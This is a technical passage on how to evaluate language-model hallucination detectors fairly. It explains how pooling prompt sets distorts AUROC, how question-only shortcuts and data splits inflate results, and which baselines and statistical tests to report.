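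None of these studies trains a probe on ordinary questions and measures its AUROC on false premises or on prompts about invented entities. The hallucinations that Obeso and colleagues studied come closest, but there the model invents the name while answering, whereas a prompt about an invented animal already contains the false name. Sycophancy is similar to accepting a false premise, since in both the model goes along with the user, so the failed transfer from sycophancy is a reason for caution. The results of Tan and colleagues are more encouraging. On errors that a model always repeated, their probes did only somewhat worse when trained on a different question set than when trained on the same one.

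### Agreement between metrics on different datasets

The methods in *OpenHalDet* judge a response without a reference answer. Kulkarni and colleagues studied metrics that mostly compare a response with a reference or a supplied text, and found that their performance also depends heavily on the dataset. The table shows each metric's weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and other responses, weighted by how common each type is. The first three datasets are parts of Begin, a collection of dialogues based on supplied texts. The last row gives the score for flagging every response as hallucinated, calculated from the share of hallucinations in each dataset.

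| Metric | Begin CMU | Begin TC | Begin WoW | HaluEval dialogue | HaluEval questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Critic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| K-BertScore | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Q² | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Flagging everything | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Critic, a classifier trained on dialogues, performs best on one part of Begin and worst on both parts of HaluEval. Q², which generates questions from the response and checks their answers against the supplied text, performs best on HaluEval's questions, but on all of Begin it does worse than flagging every response.

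K-BertScore, which measures how similar the response is to the supplied text, flagged nearly every response in the first two sets. Because about 82% of those responses were hallucinated, this gave it a weighted F1 of about 0.75. On Begin TC, even the judge scored slightly lower than it would have by flagging everything. Kulkarni and colleagues also set the thresholds for K-BertScore and Q² to maximise their weighted F1 on each dataset, so the table probably overstates how well these two detectors perform.

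The paper calls its judge GPT-4, but its appendix names the model as GPT-4o-mini, which also labels the responses in *OpenHalDet*. The judge was the most consistent metric in the table, but its weaker result on question answering is a reason to check *OpenHalDet*'s labels against human ones.

Kulkarni and colleagues also had models from a pool of 37 answer the questions in TruthfulQA. They had no human labels for these answers, so they could test only whether the metrics agreed with each other. Most of the correlations were weak. For example, the metrics disagreed on Google's Gemma models, which often declined to answer. These models scored poorly on K-BertScore, because an abstention has little in common with a reference answer, but well on Critic and the judge.

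## What goes wrong when the two kinds of set are mixed

If an evaluator merges the responses from both kinds of set and reports one AUROC, that figure includes many comparisons between responses to different kinds of prompt. A detector can do well on these comparisons just by recognising which set a prompt came from.

### The four parts of a pooled AUROC

AUROC compares hallucinated responses with correct ones in pairs. With two sets there are four kinds of pair, because each response can come from either set, and the pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the four:

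pooled AUROC = Σ (H_a / H) × (C_b / C) × A_ab

H_a is the number of hallucinated responses in set a, C_b is the number of correct responses in set b, and H and C are the totals. A_ab is the AUROC for hallucinated responses from set a against correct ones from set b. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) proves the formula for any number of groups. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of bias in medical predictions, uses the two-group version and credits the cross-group terms to earlier work by Kallus and Zhou.

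Suppose the verifiable set has 200 hallucinated and 800 correct responses, and the inducing set has 900 hallucinated and 100 correct. One detector only recognises inducing prompts, and scores every response to them 1 and every other response 0. A second detector has an AUROC of 0.75 on all four kinds of pair.

| Hallucinated response from | Correct response from | Pairs | Weight | Prompt recogniser | Steady detector |
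|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable set | Verifiable set | 160,000 | 0.162 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Verifiable set | Inducing set | 20,000 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Inducing set | Verifiable set | 720,000 | 0.727 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Inducing set | Inducing set | 90,000 | 0.091 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Either | Either | 990,000 | 1 | 0.854 | 0.75 |

The prompt recogniser cannot distinguish hallucinated from correct responses within either set, but its pooled AUROC is 0.854, well above the steady detector's 0.75. Only a quarter of the pairs come from within one set. Almost three quarters compare a hallucinated response to an inducing prompt with a correct response to a verifiable question, and the recogniser ranks all of those correctly.

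For a detector of this kind, the formula simplifies to:

pooled AUROC = 0.5 + (h − c)/2

Here h is the inducing set's share of all hallucinated responses (900/1,100 = 0.818) and c is its share of all correct ones (100/900 = 0.111). If both sets had the same base rate, h and c would be equal and the recogniser would score 0.5. Its advantage therefore comes entirely from the difference in base rates, which is usually large because builders choose inducing prompts that cause errors.

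Pooling can also make a good detector look bad. Suppose a detector ranks every hallucinated response above every correct one within each set, but gives all responses to inducing prompts lower scores than all responses to verifiable questions. An uncertainty score could do this if the target model is more confident in its answers to the inducing prompts. The detector's AUROC is 1 in both sets, but its pooled AUROC is 0.27 because it orders all 720,000 pairs in the third row incorrectly and the rest correctly.

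*HalluPrism* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, combines four datasets that test different weaknesses, such as naming objects that are not in the picture or getting spatial relations wrong. On the pooled data, a classifier given only the name of the dataset each example came from predicted the type of failure with an AUROC of 0.976. Adding the model's confidence raised this to 0.986. A new method could therefore score 0.98 on the same data while barely outperforming a classifier that uses only the dataset's name.

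Sets can also differ in where their responses come from. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six sets. In four of these, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, the prompt included ready-made correct and false answers. A score based only on the similarity of the answer texts had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, but about 0.5 on the two sets with freely written responses. Comparing detectors with this score is somewhat unfair to them, because it uses the reference answer, which they do not have. But if an evaluator merges ready-made answers with a model's own, a detector can use the difference in style to tell which set a response came from.

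### Rankings that reverse when sets are mixed

Reversals also occur with real detectors and ordinary questions. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, reanalysed 11,019 published answers by the model Stable LM 2 12B. The answers came from four question sets, including TriviaQA and the mathematics set GSM8K. Each answer had scores from 35 uncertainty methods, which gave 595 pairs of methods to compare.

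Half of the answers were used to explore and the other half to check the results. In the second half, one method beat the other within all four sets in 239 comparisons. In 66 of those, some mix of the sets gave the losing method the higher pooled AUROC. Mixing just two sets was enough to produce each of these reversals. For example, the probability of the whole answer beat a score based on agreement among sampled answers by at least 0.014 AUROC in every set, but was 0.079 behind in one mix.

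These counts depend heavily on the labels. For one of the sets, the published labels required an exact match with the reference. Movahhedrad and colleagues found 62 reversals of this kind in the exploratory half, and only 13 of them also appeared in the second half under all three labelling methods they tried. They also searched for mixes that cause a reversal, so 66 in 239 is not the chance that an arbitrary mix would cause one. On the other hand, none of the four sets consists of prompts chosen to induce hallucinations, and adding such a set would usually make the base rates differ more.

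Replacing each raw score with its rank among scores from the same set removed all 66 reversals. This suggests that the methods' scores were simply higher in some sets than in others. To use such ranks in a product, one has to know which kind of prompt each response answers.

### Adjusting for the set

Medical statisticians dealt with the same problem long before language models. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, give the example of PSA, a blood protein used to screen for prostate cancer. Older men tend to have higher PSA levels and are also more likely to have the cancer. If researchers pool men of all ages, the ROC curve for PSA partly reflects these age differences and overstates how accurate the test is among men of the same age. Researchers usually want to know how well PSA separates men with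 cancer from men of the same age without it.

Pooling can also make a test look worse. If age raised PSA but had no relation to cancer, the pooled curve would be below the curve for men of any single age. Pooling applies the same threshold to everyone, which would give older men more false alarms.

Janes and Pepe propose a covariate-adjusted ROC curve, where the covariate is the characteristic to adjust for, such as age. For detectors, the covariate is the prompt set. At each false positive rate, every set gets its own threshold, chosen to produce that rate among its correct responses. The adjusted true positive rate is then the average over the sets, weighted by their shares of the hallucinated responses. The area under this curve is:

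adjusted AUROC = Σ (H_a / H) × A_aa

This leaves out the pairs from different sets. In the worked example, the prompt recogniser gets 0.5 and the steady detector gets 0.75, so the steady detector now correctly ranks higher. *ROCnReg* (2020) describes a package for the statistical language R that estimates both the pooled and the adjusted curve.

The adjusted figure still hides differences in a detector's performance between the two sets. A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 on the verifiable set and 0.60 on the inducing set would get an adjusted figure of 0.18 × 0.85 + 0.82 × 0.60 = 0.65, because the inducing set has 82% of the hallucinated responses. The evaluator should therefore publish the two within-set AUROCs beside the adjusted figure.

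Even the within-set figures are not fully comparable. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) shows that AUROC gives more weight to thresholds where a group's scores are concentrated. If a detector's scores are mostly between 0.1 and 0.4 on trivia and between 0.6 and 0.9 on false premises, the two AUROCs reflect its performance at different thresholds. The paper's example is a policy of detaining every defendant with a risk score above 7, which affects a different share of each demographic group. It recommends comparing groups at the threshold the policy uses. For a detector, this means subtracting the false positive rate from the true positive rate at the product's threshold, separately for each set.

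### Predicting errors from the question alone

Keeping the two sets apart does not remove every shortcut, because a single set can also contain several kinds of question with different error rates. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) measured the effect of such differences on classifiers that predict, before a model answers, whether its answer will be wrong. These classifiers can use information about the model, such as whether it has learned the fact, or about the question, such as its topic.

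To isolate the second source, Seo and colleagues used only the question to predict whether the target model, LLaMA-3-8B, had answered it correctly. They passed each question through a sentence encoder, a small network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and trained a classifier on those numbers. The encoder has 22.7 million parameters, less than 0.3% as many as LLaMA-3-8B. This question-only baseline had no access to LLaMA's activations, probabilities or answer, but it still reached an AUROC of 0.826 on ParaRel (factual prompts in 31 domains), 0.701 on HotpotQA and 0.667 on Mintaka (trivia questions written by crowd workers). With the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA as the target model, the AUROC on ParaRel rose to 0.860.

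Several features of the questions make this possible:

- Topic: on ParaRel, LLaMA got most questions right in some domains and most wrong in others.
- Type: on Mintaka, it answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of those that ask for a number.
- Missing references: ParaRel accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, though he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A classifier can learn that questions about a person's field are often marked wrong.
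- Time: models often get questions such as "How old is Barack Obama?" wrong.

Seo and colleagues then removed some of these clues by taking yes-or-no and numerical questions out of Mintaka, and comparison questions, which often offer two possible answers, out of HotpotQA. For some tests, they also trained the classifiers on one group of domains and tested them on another. The table compares the question-only baseline with a probe that uses LLaMA's activations. Seo and colleagues made the Explain set, which contains requests to describe a person, place or work.

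| Set | Question-only baseline | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, types removed | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.12 |
| Mintaka, types removed, new domains | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.11 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA, comparisons removed | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.18 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.15 |
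| Explain, new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.07 |

The paper reports differences of 0.09 and 0.12 for the original versions of Mintaka and HotpotQA, but it appears to have subtracted HaluEval's figures by mistake, so the differences given here are recalculated.

On ParaRel, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.888 to 0.703 when the test domains were new, and it was no longer the best method. Seo and colleagues tested a simpler score, which uses the probabilities of the most likely first tokens when the model is told to answer in one word. This score had an AUROC of only 0.692 on the original ParaRel but 0.731 on the new domains, where it did better than the probe.

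Lost shortcuts may explain only part of the probe's drop in accuracy. The activations that indicate missing knowledge may also differ between domains such as geography and sport, so even a probe that used only genuine information about the model could lose accuracy on new domains.

### What the subtraction measures

Seo and colleagues treat the difference between the two AUROCs as the contribution of the model's awareness of its own knowledge:

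contribution of the model's state ≈ AUROC of the probe − AUROC of the question-only baseline

This is a marginal contribution, a term from game theory for how much a result improves when one member joins a group. The calculation assumes that the encoder captures the same information about the question as LLaMA's activations do. It also assumes that the encoder contains almost no factual knowledge, or at least none related to LLaMA's, and that the two contributions to AUROC are additive.

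The last assumption is the weakest, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. Suppose two unrelated signals each have an AUROC of 0.75, with scores that follow bell curves of equal width. Their best combination has an AUROC of 0.83. Subtraction would attribute only 0.08 to the second signal, although its own AUROC is 0.25 above chance. The difference of 0.06 on ParaRel may likewise be small only because the question-only baseline left little room for improvement, so it does not show that the probe makes little use of LLaMA's state.

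Janes and Pepe distinguish between how much a medical test adds to a covariate and how well it works among people with the same covariate value. They note that either can be high while the other is low. The subtraction corresponds to the first, and a within-set AUROC to the second.

The other two assumptions are also doubtful. An encoder trained on ordinary text may represent a famous name differently from an obscure one, and models hold more information about famous people. Fame is therefore both visible in the question and related to how much information the model has, so it does not belong clearly to either source. A small encoder could also miss some properties of the question that LLaMA represents, and the subtraction would then count them as LLaMA's self-knowledge.

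Seo and colleagues write that the difference grows when they remove the clues. It does on ParaRel and HotpotQA, but it hardly changes on Mintaka and falls by more than half on Explain. They conclude that probes generalise poorly for long answers. They also restrict their claims to quick recall of facts and do not apply the subtraction to single confidence scores, which contain too little information about the question.

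The experiment shows that a reported AUROC of 0.80 on one of these sets can be much closer to the question-only baseline than to 0.5. Running this baseline takes little compute, and it can be done for any detector, including those that read the response.

### Labels that depend only on the question

Seo and colleagues also criticise SelfAware, a dataset that combines answerable and unanswerable questions. It was built to test whether models know the limits of their knowledge, and its unanswerable questions include ones about opinions and philosophy, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The label for that question is the same whether a model has 1 billion parameters or 70 billion, and however much it knows about mountains. Seo and colleagues therefore argue that sorting these questions tests reading comprehension rather than self-knowledge.

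The criticism applies fully when an evaluator uses the dataset's own labels. If the evaluator labels the target model's responses instead, the labels depend on the model, since one model may invent an answer where another declines. But the shortcut remains if a model answers nearly all the answerable questions correctly and invents answers to nearly all the others, because the type of question then still predicts the label almost perfectly. In that case, SelfAware is like a verifiable-answer set merged with an inducing set. Matched control prompts make this shortcut harder to use.

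### Comparing responses to the same question

Comparing only responses to the same question completely rules out question-side shortcuts. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) collected ten responses to each question and calculated AUROC both across all questions and within questions. The within-question AUROC compares hallucinated responses only with correct responses to the same question. A detector that gives one score per question, such as semantic entropy, always gets a within-question AUROC of 0.5. The table shows the results on TruthfulQA for three detectors trained on activations, including the paper's own, LOTUS.

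| Detector | Qwen2.5 7B, all questions | Qwen2.5 7B, within questions | Llama 3.1 8B, all questions | Llama 3.1 8B, within questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.775 | 0.678 | 0.796 | 0.678 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.854 | 0.785 | 0.891 | 0.835 |
| LOTUS | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.892 | 0.827 |

HARP's score drops by about 0.10 to 0.12 and the other two detectors' scores by about 0.06 to 0.07, so part of each detector's result on TruthfulQA probably comes from identifying questions the model tends to get wrong. On TyDiQA-GP, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer, HARP did slightly better within questions than across them.

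However, the two versions cover different questions. A question provides no within-question pairs if all ten responses are hallucinated or all ten are correct, so the within-question measure cannot test a detector on misconceptions that the model repeats every time. The remaining questions are those the model answers correctly only some of the time, and these may be harder for a detector even without any shortcut.

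Sharma and colleagues also show that HARP scores higher when responses to the same question appear in both the training and the test data, which is how its released program splits them. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5 7B, its AUROC was 0.852 with that split and 0.775 when the test questions were new. On the open version of Natural Questions, it was 0.810 and 0.677, respectively.

### When recognising risky prompts is useful

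A detector that only recognises the type of prompt may still be useful in a product, because users don't care why it works. If false-premise questions usually make a model hallucinate, a warning on every such question will often be right. Movahhedrad and colleagues consider pooled AUROC the right measure when one score has to rank responses from all tasks together, and the average of each task's AUROC the right measure when responses are ranked only within each task.

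But the test then has to contain the same mix of prompts as the product receives. In the worked example, half of the prompts are inducing prompts. The next table shows the recogniser's pooled AUROC for other mixes, with the base rates kept at 20% for verifiable questions and 90% for inducing prompts. The steady detector scores 0.75 in every row.

| Share of inducing prompts | Prompt recogniser, pooled AUROC | Share of all hallucinations it flags |
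|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.521 | 4% |
| 5% | 0.592 | 19% |
| 20% | 0.750 | 53% |
| 50% | 0.854 | 82% |
| 90% | 0.723 | 98% |

The recogniser is ahead only if inducing prompts make up between about 20% and 88% of the total. Few products are likely to receive that many. When inducing prompts make up 5% of the total, the recogniser flags less than a fifth of the hallucinations, but 90% of its flags are right, so it could still be a useful addition to another detector.

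An evaluator who knows the product's mix of prompts can correct for it by reweighting the existing test responses. *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers with respect to the area under the receiver operating characteristics curve in two-phase case–control studies* addresses the same problem in medical research, where a study may sample some groups of patients at higher rates than others. It weights each patient by the inverse of the probability of being sampled. To represent a product with 5% inducing prompts, the evaluator in the example would give each response to an inducing prompt a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and every other response a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

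The right mix is not enough, because the target model must also keep making the same errors. If a new version hallucinates on only 20% of the inducing prompts, both sets have the same base rate and the recogniser's AUROC falls to 0.5, whatever the mix. The product's trick questions must also resemble those in the test, and the results on new ParaRel domains show how much performance can drop when they don't.

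The harm from a false alarm also matters, and it depends on what the product does with a flagged answer. Looking up the facts only wastes some computation, but withholding the answer keeps users from seeing any wrongly flagged response that corrects a false premise.

Some signals available before the answer do carry over to new questions. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on activations recorded just after a model had read a trivia question, using models from three families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on a variety of other knowledge datasets, and did better than the models' stated confidence and baselines without access to activations. The researchers take this as evidence that the probes detect more than the peculiarities of one dataset. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that probes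 predicted the difficulty of competition mathematics problems better than baselines based on the problems' words or length. These results are a reason not to dismiss every prediction made from the question as a shortcut. However, they concern ordinary knowledge and mathematics, and do not show that such probes recognise false premises or misconceptions.

### Base rates and precision

Precision cannot be compared across the two kinds of set even if nobody merges them. If p is the base rate, r the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then:

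precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The table applies this to a good detector, a poor one and a rule that flags every response.

| Detector | Precision, 20% hallucinated | Precision, 90% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of hallucinated and 10% of correct responses | 67% | 99% |
| Flags 60% of hallucinated and 40% of correct responses | 27% | 93% |
| Flags everything | 20% | 90% |

If one paper reported 93% for the poor detector on prompts that induce hallucinations, and another reported 67% for the good detector on trivia, the poor detector would seem better. Both detectors would have an F1 of 0.73.

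The area under the precision-recall curve, which Manakul and colleagues used to evaluate SelfCheckGPT, has the same weakness. A result of 0.85 would be excellent on the verifiable set, where random scores give about 0.20, but worse than random on the inducing set, where they give about 0.90.

A reader can convert a published precision to another base rate by using odds, the share of flags that are right divided by the share that are wrong:

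odds that a flag is right = (r / f) × p / (1 − p)

For the good detector, r/f is 8. At a base rate of 20%, the odds are 8 × 0.25 = 2, which is a probability of 67%. At a base rate of 90%, they are 8 × 9 = 72, or a probability of 99%. The conversion works only if r and f are the same on both sets, so an evaluator has to measure whether they are.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose AUROC as their main measure because their six sets differ in label balance. This is a good reason if AUROC is computed separately for each set. Once the sets are merged, their base rates affect the AUROC by changing the weights of the four kinds of pair.

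Merging also affects precision. If the good detector in the worked example has the same error rates on both sets, it makes 880 correct flags and 90 false ones, for a precision of 91%. In a product where 5% of prompts are inducing, 23.5% of responses would be hallucinated, and the detector's precision would be 71%.

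## Running a fair comparison between detectors

Mistakes made before anyone computes an AUROC can spoil a comparison between detectors, and some of them cannot be fixed later. The steps below are in the order an evaluator should take them, starting before the target model answers any questions.

### 1. Split the questions

A trained detector, such as a probe, needs separate questions for training, validation (choosing its settings) and the final test. All responses to a question and its rewordings should go into the same set, and so should a hallucination-inducing prompt and its control. Otherwise a probe can learn to recognize a question the model gets wrong, then flag every answer to it in the test regardless of the answer's content.

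*CHORD*, which tests detectors on models outside their training data, uses a split of this kind. The researchers took up to 10,000 questions or tasks from each of seven benchmarks and assigned 80% to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing before any model had answered them. CoQA has several questions about each story, so they used only the first. In the main experiments, they trained on responses from two model families and tested on a third. Each test response therefore comes from a new model family and answers a new question, but not a new kind of question, because all seven benchmarks also supply training questions.

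In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) had the model answer each question ten times. They called a question known if at least one answer matched the reference, and unknown otherwise. They trained their detector on 75% of the known questions and tested it on the other 25% plus all the unknown ones. The held-out known questions test whether the detector works on new questions like those it trained on, and the unknown ones test whether it also flags answers when the model seems to lack the fact.

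Merging known and unknown questions can inflate a detector's AUROC, because nearly all responses to unknown questions are hallucinated. Suppose that a set has 600 known and 400 unknown questions, and that the test uses 150 of the known ones and all of the unknown ones. If the model answers 30% of the known questions falsely and hallucinates on every unknown one, the test has 105 correct responses and 445 hallucinated ones, about 90% of which come from unknown questions. A score that only separated unknown questions from known ones would have an AUROC of 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95. A separate AUROC for the known questions would show whether the detector can also distinguish hallucinated responses from correct ones.

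Hu and colleagues describe this as a split by question, but Sharma and colleagues found that the program Hu's group released puts responses to the same question on both sides of the split.

Splitting the data by question may still leave the same topics in both parts. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares a random split of ScientistQA, which has several questions about each person, with a split that keeps each person's questions together. The table shows AUROC for a method called exact perturbation and for a small neural network trained on activations.

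| Target model | Detector | Random split | Split by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Exact perturbation | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| Llama | Neural network | 0.904 | 0.765 |
| Mistral | Exact perturbation | 0.846 | 0.824 |
| Mistral | Neural network | 0.867 | 0.681 |
| Qwen | Exact perturbation | 0.887 | 0.861 |
| Qwen | Neural network | 0.863 | 0.713 |

On Mistral, the neural network beats the other detector with a random split but loses to it by 0.143 when the people in the test set don't appear in the training data. The random split makes the comparison unfair because it helps the neural network much more than the other detector.

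Shared material does not always have this effect. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect corrupted reasoning, and keeping all variants of a problem in the same split changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003 on any of five models. But those probes were nearly perfect, so a shortcut could have improved them only slightly. Since evaluators can't know in advance whether shared material will affect their results, they should hold out whole topics, such as every question about Colombian municipalities in SimpleQA.

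Detectors should also be tested on types of inducing prompt they were not trained on. A probe trained on false-premise questions and tested on other false-premise questions may have learned only to recognize that type of question. A stricter test trains the probe on misconceptions and invented entities, tests it on false premises, and then repeats this with each of the other types held out. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* did this with five types of reasoning error, training on four and testing on the fifth, and its probes still detected the held-out type.

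Another experiment in *CHORD* suggests that detectors often perform worse on new kinds of data. The experiment kept the target model fixed, with detectors trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. The ordinary trained detectors had average AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.68. InterrogateLLM, which needs no training and checks whether the model can reconstruct the question from its answer, had 0.715. The paper's own detector had 0.780. Only one of the seven benchmarks, TruthfulQA, is built around misconceptions, so these averages mostly reflect other kinds of task.

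### 2. Collect one set of responses

Next, the evaluator fixes the version of the target model, the wording of the prompts, the temperature and the maximum response length, and generates the responses once. Every detector judges the same responses and is scored against the same labels. Detectors that compare samples should also use the same samples, because a method that gets 20 samples has more information than one that gets five. The *CHORD* experiments gave each of these detectors ten samples.

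Published figures show why this matters. The table gives AUROC for two detectors that three papers tested on versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Detector and question set | *OpenHalDet* | *CHORD* | *HARP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, TriviaQA | 0.910 | 0.655 | 0.763 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.709 | 0.707 | 0.687 |
| Perplexity, TruthfulQA | 0.616 | 0.655 | 0.714 |
| Semantic entropy, TruthfulQA | 0.551 | 0.699 | 0.594 |

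Perplexity beats semantic entropy on both sets in two of the papers and loses on both in the third. One possible reason is that the papers label responses differently. Li and colleagues drop abstentions, *CHORD* counts them as truthful, and Hu and colleagues label responses using word overlap and a similarity model. The sampling and prompts also differ, so nobody can tell from the published figures which difference is responsible. Anyone who compares detectors using results from different papers could get almost any ranking.

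### 3. Choose directions, settings and thresholds on validation data

The evaluator should use the validation data to decide whether a high score means a risky response, and keep that direction for every test set. *CHORD* follows this rule, setting the direction using only the models it trained on, and reports AUROCs as low as 0.47.

Using the test set to choose whether high or low scores indicate hallucination can change how detectors rank. Hu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.305 for perplexity on the reading-comprehension set TyDiQA, the worst of seven detectors. With the scores reversed, its AUROC would be 0.695, the third best.

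A detector's other settings should also be chosen using validation data. Hu and colleagues tried feature sizes from 32 to 1,024 and kept 256 because it worked best, but they describe only training and test sets. If they compared the sizes on the test set, their reported AUROC is somewhat too high.

The validation part of the verifiable set also supplies the threshold, which then stays the same for the inducing and control prompts.

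Darshan and colleagues describe some easy checks for mistakes in the program. When they shuffled the labels, their detectors' performance fell to chance. They also replaced the features with random numbers, which gave AUROCs within 0.06 of 0.5, and altered the reference answers to confirm that the features did not depend on them. Shuffling would also expose a program that picks the score's direction on the test set, because its AUROC would average more than 0.5 over many shuffles. It would not expose shared topics, because it also breaks the link between topic and label.

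### 4. Add three baselines

Every results table should include three simple scores:

- Response length, counted in tokens. Length alone has matched or beaten published detectors in some tests.
- The question text only, with a small classifier trained on the same questions as the probes. Seo and colleagues showed how much such a classifier can predict from a question's topic and type.
- Perplexity, which needs no training and no extra responses. If the target model does not expose its token probabilities, the evaluator should state that this baseline is missing.

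The main results tables in *OpenHalDet*, *CHORD* and *HARP* include perplexity but neither of the other two. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) includes an even simpler version of the second, the number of words in the question and its accompanying passage.

If a detector does no better than the response-length baseline, it may be measuring only length. If it does no better than the question-only classifier, it may not be using the response at all. A detector that needs ten extra responses has to beat perplexity by enough to justify the added computation.

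### 5. Work out how precise each AUROC is

An AUROC from a small test set can be far from the value that a larger set would give. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for its standard error in 1982. With H hallucinated and C correct responses and an AUROC of A, it is:

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (H − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (C − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (H × C) )

Q₁ is the probability that two random hallucinated responses both score higher than one random correct response. Q₂ is the probability that one hallucinated response scores higher than two correct ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

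For an AUROC of 0.60 with 80 hallucinated and 80 correct responses, Q₁ = 0.6/1.4 = 0.429, Q₂ = 0.72/1.6 = 0.450 and A² = 0.36. The formula gives:

SE = √( [0.24 + 79 × 0.0686 + 79 × 0.0900] / 6,400 ) = √(12.77 / 6,400) = 0.045

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about ±0.09, so the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.69. The 20% test split of TruthfulQA in *OpenHalDet* is about this size. Self-evaluation with Llama 3.2 3B had an AUROC of 0.592 there, with a published interval of 0.503 to 0.680. A 10% test split, as in *CHORD*, has only about 82 TruthfulQA questions. If half of the responses were hallucinated, the interval around 0.60 would be ±0.12.

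Halving the interval takes four times as many responses. Detectors that need no training can use all 817 TruthfulQA questions, which would give an interval of about ±0.04 if half of the responses were hallucinated. For trained detectors, the evaluator can divide the questions into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been tested. The evaluator should calculate the AUROC within each part and then average the five values, because separately trained probes may produce scores on different scales.

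### 6. Test the difference between two detectors

Two detectors that judge the same responses tend to find the same ones difficult, so their AUROCs rise and fall together from one sample to the next. The difference between them is therefore usually more precise than their separate intervals suggest. If r is the correlation between the two AUROCs over repeated samples, then:

SE of the difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂ )

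On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.2 3B, SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.663 and perplexity had 0.558, and Li and colleagues give intervals of about ±0.09 for both. The interval for the difference of 0.105 depends on r, the correlation between the two AUROC estimates. It would be ±0.13 and include zero if r were 0, but ±0.08 and exclude zero if r were 0.6. The separate intervals are therefore not enough to tell which detector is better, and Li and colleagues warn that they are not pairwise tests.

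A paired bootstrap measures the difference directly, without an estimate of r:

1. Draw questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, take both detectors' scores for the same response.
3. Calculate both AUROCs and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

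If the test set has several responses to the same question, or an inducing prompt with its control, the evaluator should resample them as a group, because treating them as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. The bootstrap also doesn't capture the variation from retraining the probe or generating new responses. Repeating the whole experiment with several random seeds would show how large that variation is.

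Comparing many detectors can also produce significant differences by chance. The 16 detectors in *OpenHalDet* form 120 pairs, so even if all 16 were equally good, we would expect about six pairs on each dataset to differ significantly at the 5% level. The evaluator should therefore name the main comparison before seeing the results.

To test whether the ranking changes between sets, the evaluator calculates the difference between detectors A and B on each set, then subtracts one difference from the other:

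change = (A − B on verifiable questions) − (A − B on inducing prompts)

The two sets have different questions, so the evaluator resamples each separately and calculates the change in A's advantage each time. If the interval for this change excludes zero, A's advantage depends on the set. This does not show that the ranking reverses, since A could lead by 0.10 on one set and by 0.02 on the other. Showing a reversal requires A to lead on one set and B on the other, with an interval for each lead that excludes zero.

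A detector's lead has not necessarily changed just because it is statistically clear on one set of prompts and unclear on another. Suppose detector A leads by 0.05 on 2,000 trivia questions, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.08, and by 0.04 on 150 inducing prompts, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.13. The two leads are almost the same size, though only the first is statistically clear.

### 7. Report each set separately

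For each set, the report should give the number of hallucinated, correct and abstaining responses, and the AUROC with its confidence interval. It should also state the rule used to set the threshold and give the resulting detection and false alarm rates for each set.

An unweighted average of the AUROCs can supplement the scores for individual sets. It avoids the comparisons between sets that distort a pooled AUROC, but it can hide a failure on one of them. TruthfulQA is one of the 17 datasets in *OpenHalDet*'s overall average, so a 0.20 drop in a detector's AUROC there would lower the average by only about 0.012.

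The number of extra responses or tokens is a more useful measure of a detector's computation than running time alone. Li and colleagues report that sampling-based detectors needed five extra responses and 224 extra tokens per question, while self-evaluation needed one extra response with 68 tokens. They list 5.1 seconds for SAR, one of the sampling-based detectors, and more than 430 seconds for others that use the same five samples, probably because the time for SAR leaves out generating the samples.

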